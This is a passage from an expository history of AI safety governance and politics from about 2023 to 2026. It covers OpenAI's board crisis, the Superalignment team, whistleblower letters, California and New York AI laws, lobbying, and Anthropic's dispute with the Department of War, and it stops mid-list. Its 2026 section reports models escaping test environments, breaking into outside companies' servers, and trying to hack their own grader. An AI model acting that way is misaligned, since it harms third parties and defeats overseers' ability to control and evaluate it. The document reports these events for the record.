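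Toner testified that no single event had led to the decision. She described a "pattern of behavior" that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman denied being dishonest. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whom to believe.

Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). If the chief executive misinforms colleagues about a safety review, his honesty is a safety problem, even if no particular model has alarmed the board. Murati had nonetheless worked for his return, and she later said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without him.

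### Corporate structure as a safeguard

The directors had the legal authority to run OpenAI but could not run it without its staff. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave credible, because they could move to a company that already had the money and the computers. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Aprill and colleagues suggest that the letter would have meant more if its signers had not had this financial interest.

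The directors also made mistakes that the structure did not force on them. They gave hundreds of people almost no explanation for removing a popular leader, although Sutskever had given the board 52 pages of evidence. A board that made its case better might have kept enough of the staff to survive, so the crisis does not prove that a charity can never restrain a company it owns. But the right to dismiss a chief executive is weak if investors and employees can respond by making the business collapse.

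OpenAI reorganised again in October 2025. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that the non-profit remained in control and now held shares worth about $130 billion. The campaign Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the plan, says the reorganisation removed safeguards, including the non-profit's right to govern AGI once OpenAI has built it. The non-profit became far richer, but with most of its wealth in OpenAI shares, it also has more to lose by slowing the company down.

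### The promise to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control an AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly access to specialised chips.

OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023 and none of what it bought later. Spread evenly over four years, it came to 5 percent of the 2023 amount each year. If OpenAI then doubled its computing power, the team's yearly share would be 2.5 percent of the total. Nobody told the team whether it would get 5 percent each year, 20 percent each year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year.

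*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said the team had never received anything close to the promised amount, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It could in theory have provided the promised computing power before the four years ended, but it closed the team after ten months.

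The team published one notable experiment, in December 2023. It used labels from a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, to train the much stronger GPT-4. GPT-4 often did better than the weaker model, which offered some hope that people might one day supervise machines smarter than they are. According to one of Kahn's sources, a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

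Sutskever, who had not returned to work after the board crisis, announced his departure in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of computing power had worsened after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever's influence, while another said it had existed from the start.

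OpenAI reassigned the team's roughly 25 members. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, and in June Sutskever co-founded a laboratory called Safe Superintelligence.

### The exit agreements

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, partly because they feared losing their shares in OpenAI. The company required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left in April 2024 and refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth.

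After Vox reported the terms in May, Altman wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed", that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Altman may have signed them without reading closely, but other executives had used the terms to pressure departing employees. Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released them from the promise not to criticise it unless the promise had been mutual.

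### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter. Six signed anonymously. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), they argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and that existing whistleblower law did not protect them well enough. Such law mostly covers reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were legal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

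1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money an employee has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert body.
3. It will let employees raise concerns with those bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

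A company could object that the fourth principle lets each employee decide when the other channels have failed. The letter limits this discretion by accepting that employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel, once one exists. OpenAI had set up an anonymous hotline in March, but the letter also called for a route to regulators and independent experts. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, also distinguished trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions.

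The letter lists risks from entrenched inequality to human extinction, which covers the concerns of both research communities. The laws that followed were narrower. Since January 2026, California has protected staff who assess or manage serious safety risks at the largest AI developers when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not protect them if they tell the press. The developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An employee who found that a model discriminated against job applicants would have to rely on older laws. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers more broadly.

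### Five ways to influence a company

Researchers in both communities have tried much the same methods, with mixed results:

| Method | A result | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Working inside | Twitter mostly dropped its photo-cropping program after its ethics team found bias | OpenAI refused most of Superalignment's requests for extra chips |
| Publishing | Microsoft's software made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women after "Gender Shades" | Companies kept building larger language models after "Stochastic Parrots", and Gebru lost her job at Google |
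| Resigning | OpenAI changed its exit terms after Kokotajlo refused to sign and the press reported them | OpenAI closed Superalignment when Leike left |
| Founding a rival | Anthropic adopted the first company policy tying safeguards to dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed | Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway |
| Outside evaluation | OpenAI fixed two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one working day after US government testers found them in 2025 | Paul Christiano's centre tested early versions of GPT-4 but never had access to the one OpenAI released |

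Most of the researchers' successes required little sacrifice from the companies. Twitter did not need the cropping program, and OpenAI lost almost nothing by letting former employees speak. Most of their failures involved computing power, larger models or release dates, on which the companies were competing with each other. Resignation also worked best when it was publicized. If Vox had not reported the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement, Kokotajlo would have lost his shares by refusing to sign it, and nothing would have changed for anyone else.

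## 2024 to early 2026: Political opposition and organised lobbying

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to keep the largest AI models from causing catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. By the following summer President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the House of Representatives had voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Officials in both American parties, and in Britain, increasingly treated AI as a source of growth and an area of competition with China. Researchers who had spent 2023 advising governments took their case to the public. Companies that opposed new rules prepared to spend over $100 million on elections.

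### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, publish a safety plan and be able to shut down every copy the developer controlled. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes the model committed with little supervision.

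Developers could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. California could have fined a developer up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, but only for violations that did harm or posed an imminent threat. For a model with a computing cost of $200 million, the maximum fines would have been $20 million and $60 million.

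Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, which Bengio called "a bare minimum for effective regulation" (Kohler, *All Eyes on Sacramento*, 2024). Elon Musk also backed it. So did more than 100 employees of the leading AI companies, including Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024). Anthropic withheld its support pending amendments. After Wiener dropped a planned new regulator and the criminal penalties for perjury, the company gave the bill measured support, saying that serious misuse might be only one to three years away.

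OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

AI-ethics researchers were divided. Alex Hanna of DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, told KQED that lawmakers had focused too much on existential risk and should consider banning face recognition in criminal investigations. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a group that campaigns on technology and inequality, called the bill's passage important progress. She had lobbied for another bill, AB 2930, which would have banned discriminatory AI in housing, finance, insurance and health care, with fines of $25,000 per violation. A committee narrowed it to employment, and its author withdrew it.

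AB 2930 faced heavy lobbying, so its failure may not be a case of extinction warnings crowding out present harms. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and nearly 100 other companies opposed it, including Pfizer and the dating app Bumble. Far more companies use software to make decisions about people than train $100 million models, so a law against biased software draws more opponents.

### The case against the bill

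Andrew Ng argued that the state should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The analogy works well for most harms, since a bank that uses a model to refuse loans can be taken to court for it. It works less well for terrorism, because a ban on misuse won't deter a terrorist and the developer may be the last party able to prevent the harm.

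The dispute over open models, which anyone can download and modify, was the most heated. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that nobody would build on a model that its maker could switch off. Yann LeCun said that without open models "AI start-ups will just die", as The Nation (2024) reported. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the shutdown rule applied only to copies the developer controlled, so downloaded models would contain no kill switch. That answered Li's objection, but developers still had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause a critical harm. This was harder to resolve, because a company that gives its model away can't see how others modify it. Companies could reasonably fear that not publishing was safest.

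Opponents also thought the evidence was thin. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said the bill addressed hypothetical risks rather than demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and job losses. Academics from across the University of California called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" in a statement published by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce. This was a fair description of the public evidence in 2024, but it soon became less accurate. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. That November it reported that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

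Some of the criticism was wrong. Y Combinator spread the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, and Brookings published an article rebutting it. The claim was based on a perjury clause that covered false statements to the state, and Wiener removed the criminal penalty before the final vote.

### The veto, and what replaced the bill

Newsom (2024) agreed in his veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that size is a poor guide to danger, because a small specialised model might be more dangerous than a large one. The release of R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 gave this objection some support. R1 competed with OpenAI's best on reasoning tests. Its underlying model used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, that training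 took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is about a thirtieth of the threshold in SB 1047.

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but required much less of the companies above it. An expert group that Newsom had appointed, co-led by Li, had recommended an approach based on disclosure.

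New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, which was closer to SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing its entire text with California's, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) sets out what changed:

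| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million | developers of models over 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | developers that spent over $100 million on computing for such models | same as SB 53 |
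| Harm to prevent | mass casualties or $500 million of damage | over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ability to shut the model down | yes | no | no | no |
| Yearly outside audit | yes | no | yes | no |
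| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | yes | yes | yes | no |

Both surviving laws shorten the reporting time to 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company large enough to face the main duties, so the penalties are unlikely to change a decision about a profitable model.

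The laws do make the companies' voluntary safety frameworks enforceable. A developer writes its own framework but must by law follow it, and must publish any important change with a justification. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. California therefore has a reporting procedure for what Nick Bostrom called the treacherous turn. New York went further in one respect by giving a new office in its financial regulator the power to write additional rules.

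None of these laws deals with discrimination, which California's civil-rights agency addressed separately in rules on automated hiring decisions that took effect in October 2025.

### From Paris to New Delhi

The third international summit opened in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. Vice-President JD Vance said there that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He wanted American technology to lead the world, with little regulation and no "ideological bias". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a defence of permissionless innovation, the principle that people may try new things without first proving them safe. Supporters of this principle argue that governments can see the harm a technology does but not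 the benefits lost by delaying it.

Adamson and Madhani (2025) report in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* that more than 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration at the summit in favour of inclusive, ethical and safe AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The declaration was not binding, but it mentioned human rights, gender equality and the environment, which AI-ethics researchers had wanted on the agenda at Bletchley. Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity because it had paid too little attention to the speed of AI progress and to the risks.

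The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was about AI's "impact", and its declaration emphasised economic growth and wider access to the technology. This time the United States and Britain, as well as China, were among the 88 countries and organisations that endorsed it. The declaration was voluntary, and Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

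### The institutes' new names and the retreat from work on bias

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security", as Fortune (2025) reported. But in 2023 Rishi Sunak had promised that it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear who would now deal with bias.

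AI-risk work fared better in Britain. That month, ministers told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves", according to Parallel Parliament (2025). The institute kept its researchers working on loss of control.

In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* assigned it to test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to resist foreign regulation of American companies. The statement mentioned neither discrimination nor loss of control. But the administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, called for research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work. AI-risk researchers could still influence federal policy if they presented their subject as national security.

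The Trump administration objected to the subject of AI-ethics research itself. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, he ended both companies' duty to report on powerful models and the instructions to agencies on algorithmic discrimination. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants related to diversity or misinformation. The administration's Action Plan directed NIST, the standards agency, to remove references to diversity and misinformation from its guide to AI risks. Trump also signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requiring agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral.

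The order's supporters could cite Google's Gemini, which in 2024 drew Black and Asian people in Nazi uniforms after engineers tried to stop it from picturing nearly everyone as white. Fairness researchers would also call that a failure, but they would dispute the conclusion that looking for bias is itself biased, since nobody can tell whether a model is neutral without comparing how it treats different groups.

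The most consequential change concerned the old rule on "adverse impact", which covers unintended discrimination by employers. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to stop enforcing such rules as far as possible. Because software has no intentions, these rules are often the only practical way to challenge a biased program. Private plaintiffs can still sue under the underlying statute. In May 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let older applicants sue the software company Workday together over its hiring tools.

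### The attempts to override state laws

Since Congress had passed no general AI law, almost all the AI laws in force were state laws. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The industry reasonably complained that a start-up can't easily comply with 50 different laws, and that a model released in one state is available in all of them. But the bill would have blocked the state rules without replacing them.

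Opposition to the ban was unusually broad. AI-risk groups wanted to keep bills like SB 53 and RAISE, and AI-ethics groups wanted to protect Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Republican governors defended their states' powers, and musicians in Tennessee defended a law against imitations of their voices. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Supporters tried and failed to attach another version to a defence bill that autumn.

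Trump then acted alone, telling federal agencies on 11 December to challenge state laws that conflicted with what he called a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The Justice Department would sue, and states with burdensome laws could lose federal money for broadband. The order named only one state law, Colorado's, which Trump said might force models to give false answers. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed RAISE eight days after Trump's order. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to override the states.

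### Money and lobbying

OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to its disclosures, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 each spent about $3 million. Meta spent over $26 million that year on lobbying for all its interests, including AI.

Election spending soon far exceeded these sums. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group wants a single national framework instead of state laws. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025, including commitments. Its federal filings show about $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz and the same from Brockman and his wife, Anna. Meta put another $65 million into political groups of its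 own.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress, as its first target. It had spent over $1 million against him by early 2026. The advertisements attacked his earlier job at the data company Palantir, which worked for the immigration authorities, and hardly mentioned AI safety. Bores said he had left Palantir over that work. A super PAC can deter other politicians from supporting AI regulation by showing that they may face similar attacks, even if it does not persuade voters that regulation is bad.

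Supporters of AI safeguards organised more slowly than their opponents, partly because most of the AI-risk community's money goes to charities, which are barred from campaigning in elections. In November 2025 two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, launched Public First to support candidates of both parties who favour safeguards, hoping to raise $50 million. Anthropic gave the group's advocacy arm $20 million in February 2026. The arm does not have to name its donors, but Anthropic announced the gift.

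David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic markets itself as the careful company and may gain if rivals have to match its precautions. But SB 53 exempts small developers from its main duties, so it is poorly suited to shutting out start-ups.

AI-ethics groups had far less money to spend. When the administration published its Action Plan, AI Now and more than 90 other organisations, including unions and consumer groups, responded with a "People's AI Action Plan", in which they opposed letting technology companies write the rules for AI.

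### Protests, a bestseller and a statement

AI-risk groups began turning to the public before the political defeats. In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would put communication ahead of research, because it no longer expected to solve alignment in time. PauseAI, founded in 2023 by the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, was protesting outside AI companies' offices. Members of a more confrontational group, Stop AI, blocked OpenAI's doors and went on trial for it. In September 2025 one activist began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and another did the same at Google DeepMind in London.

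These protests were small. One of the largest, a march through London's King's Cross district in February 2026, drew a few hundred people. Their placards covered extinction, lost jobs and AI-made junk on the internet, concerns that researchers still mostly pursued separately.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, reached far more people with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that engineers grow modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers rather than designing its goals. In their view, training rewards certain behaviour, but the system may end up with quite different goals. Natural selection, for example, favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence with similarly unforeseen goals to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing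 them. They call for a treaty under which nobody could run more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and the actor Stephen Fry praised it, but the *New York Times* reviewer compared reading it to reading a Scientology manual. Some of the more useful criticism came from people who also fear advanced AI, such as William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. He thought the book's comparison with evolution was weak, because evolution could not inspect its creatures, test them and correct the next batch, as engineers can. He also expected gradual progress, which would give people chances to learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that lessons from systems too weak to take over may not hold for the first one that can, and no experiment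 on today's systems can fully settle whether they will.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Prince Harry and Meghan; and Paolo Benanti, a friar who had advised the Pope on AI. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter had come mostly from technology and academia. The new list showed that fear of superintelligence was no longer confined to one profession or party, though such different people would probably not agree on how to enforce a ban. The statement did not explain who would judge whether its conditions had been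 met, or how scientists could reach a consensus on the safety of superintelligence while its development was banned.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The Defense Department, which Trump later renamed the Department of War, signed a contract worth up to $200 million with Anthropic in July 2025. Claude became the first leading model on the department's classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

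Its officials said they had no plans for either use, and that a private supplier should not decide how an elected government's armed forces use what they buy. Amodei answered that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had fallen behind on surveillance. The government can buy records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

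On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. If he did not, Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used for his reporting rules, or to declare the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei refused, pointing out that the first threat treated Claude as essential to national security and the second treated it as a danger. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, a measure meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic later told a court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue, many times the value of the contract.

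OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night. It said the contract respected similar limits, but Sam Altman soon admitted the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added stronger wording on surveillance. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. In 2018, Google's staff had forced their managers to give up a military contract, Project Maven, whereas Anthropic's managers refused the government's terms themselves.

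Anthropic sued in March. On the 26th, Rita Lin, the judge in the Workday case, suspended Trump's ban and Hegseth's designation. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, which the department had made under a different law.

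## April to December 2026: AI incidents, staff warnings and new commitments

In April 2026, while still fighting the Department of War in court, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from the public because it was too good at hacking. Over the summer, models being tested at three companies broke into other organisations' computers, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow development down. President Trump signed a safety agreement with six companies on 29 September. By early December, nearly all the companies' commitments were still voluntary.

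### A restricted model, an encyclical and an executive order

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software. OpenAI had probably overestimated the danger of GPT-2 when it held that model back in 2019, which gave some reason to doubt Anthropic's warning. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

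In May Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. On 2 June Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release, under which companies could give the government access up to 30 days early. PPC Land points out that he had revoked Biden's reporting rules 17 months before. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts the order with the administration's earlier view that a hands-off policy would win the race with China.

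The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, and found few rules and little transparency in the process. Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. In 2023 Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency with published safety tests, but companies now had to guess what officials would accept.

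That June, Anthropic and OpenAI also disagreed about who should control the pace of AI. Anthropic said it wanted the world to be able to slow or pause development. A day earlier, OpenAI had written that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

### Models that broke out of their tests

In July OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack*, 22 July 2026). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and one still in internal testing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the models were trying to raise their score on a test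 of hacking skill, and names Modal Labs as a second target.

Days later Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. Veiga (2026) notes in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

The testers wanted the models to hack, so the hacking itself is not surprising, but nobody had asked the models to attack outside companies. In the OpenAI case, a large group of the model's agents also tried to break into the program that graded them, a clear case of reward hacking, which was one of the five problems that Dario Amodei and his co-authors had described in 2016. The incidents are good evidence that capable systems will pursue a score in ways their makers neither asked for nor foresaw, but much weaker evidence that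 such systems would seek power for its own sake. Unlike Bing's chatbot, which could only write threats in 2023, these models could also take actions.

The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused training. He said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

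California's SB 53, in force since January, may not have covered these incidents, because it requires developers to report a model that deceives them only if the deception happens outside tests.

### The letter from 1,300 employees

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. I. J. Good had described this possibility in 1965, calling it an "intelligence explosion". The employees asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed" to control the speed of automated AI development.

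On 28 July 2026, an open letter asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signatures from AI staff (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By September it had more than 1,300. Few people at the leading laboratories had signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in 2023, but the signatories of the 2026 letter included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division. Anthropic also endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

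Some people who run AI companies have asked the government for help in slowing them down. Axios compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose two laboratories would both prefer a slower race. Each can take the lead by racing if the other slows down, and loses customers and influence by slowing down if the other races. Both therefore race, and end up worse off than if they had slowed together. An agreement can solve this only if each side can check that the other is keeping it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that for AI research. The comparison holds only if a company values the lead more than it fears the added risk. An executive who expected the race to kill everyone would have a reason to stop even if rivals didn't.

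Press reports such as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated the letter's request. The signatories asked for the means to slow down, not for an actual slowdown. Fortune called the wording careful and slightly vague, which, as with the extinction statement of 2023, made it easier for executives to sign. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that followed: regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China, and the oddity of asking Washington to stop work the companies could stop themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, partly anticipated the last objection when he signed, adding that laboratories should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

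### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and the AI industry in the second week of September. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and wrote of the two companies, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, dates his announcement to Monday 7 September, while Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, dates it to the following day.

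Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but carried on because they believed any competitor would be less careful. He argued that private companies should not make such a decision alone, but he did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. Anthropic's founders had used nearly the same reasoning about competitors to justify starting the company in 2021.

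Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

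Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, most famously Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Companies could dismiss them as former employees who had lost an argument. But Hubinger and Marks still had their jobs, and the work Coxon called inadequate was their own. Coxon, unlike Leike, had worked on training models rather than making them safe. Anthropic had presented itself as the company for people who worried about safety, and had mostly escaped this kind of criticism.

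Readers could also connect Coxon's warning to the July incidents. Leike had complained about priorities and computing power inside OpenAI, which outsiders could not observe, while Marks could point to models that had broken out of tests and into real companies.

Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement, and no one has a method for calculating it. His statement about the missing plan is stronger evidence, since he is in a good position to know whether Anthropic has one.

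### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote "We must slow the pace" (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that in six to twelve months, or by September 2027 at the latest, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

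His plan had three steps:

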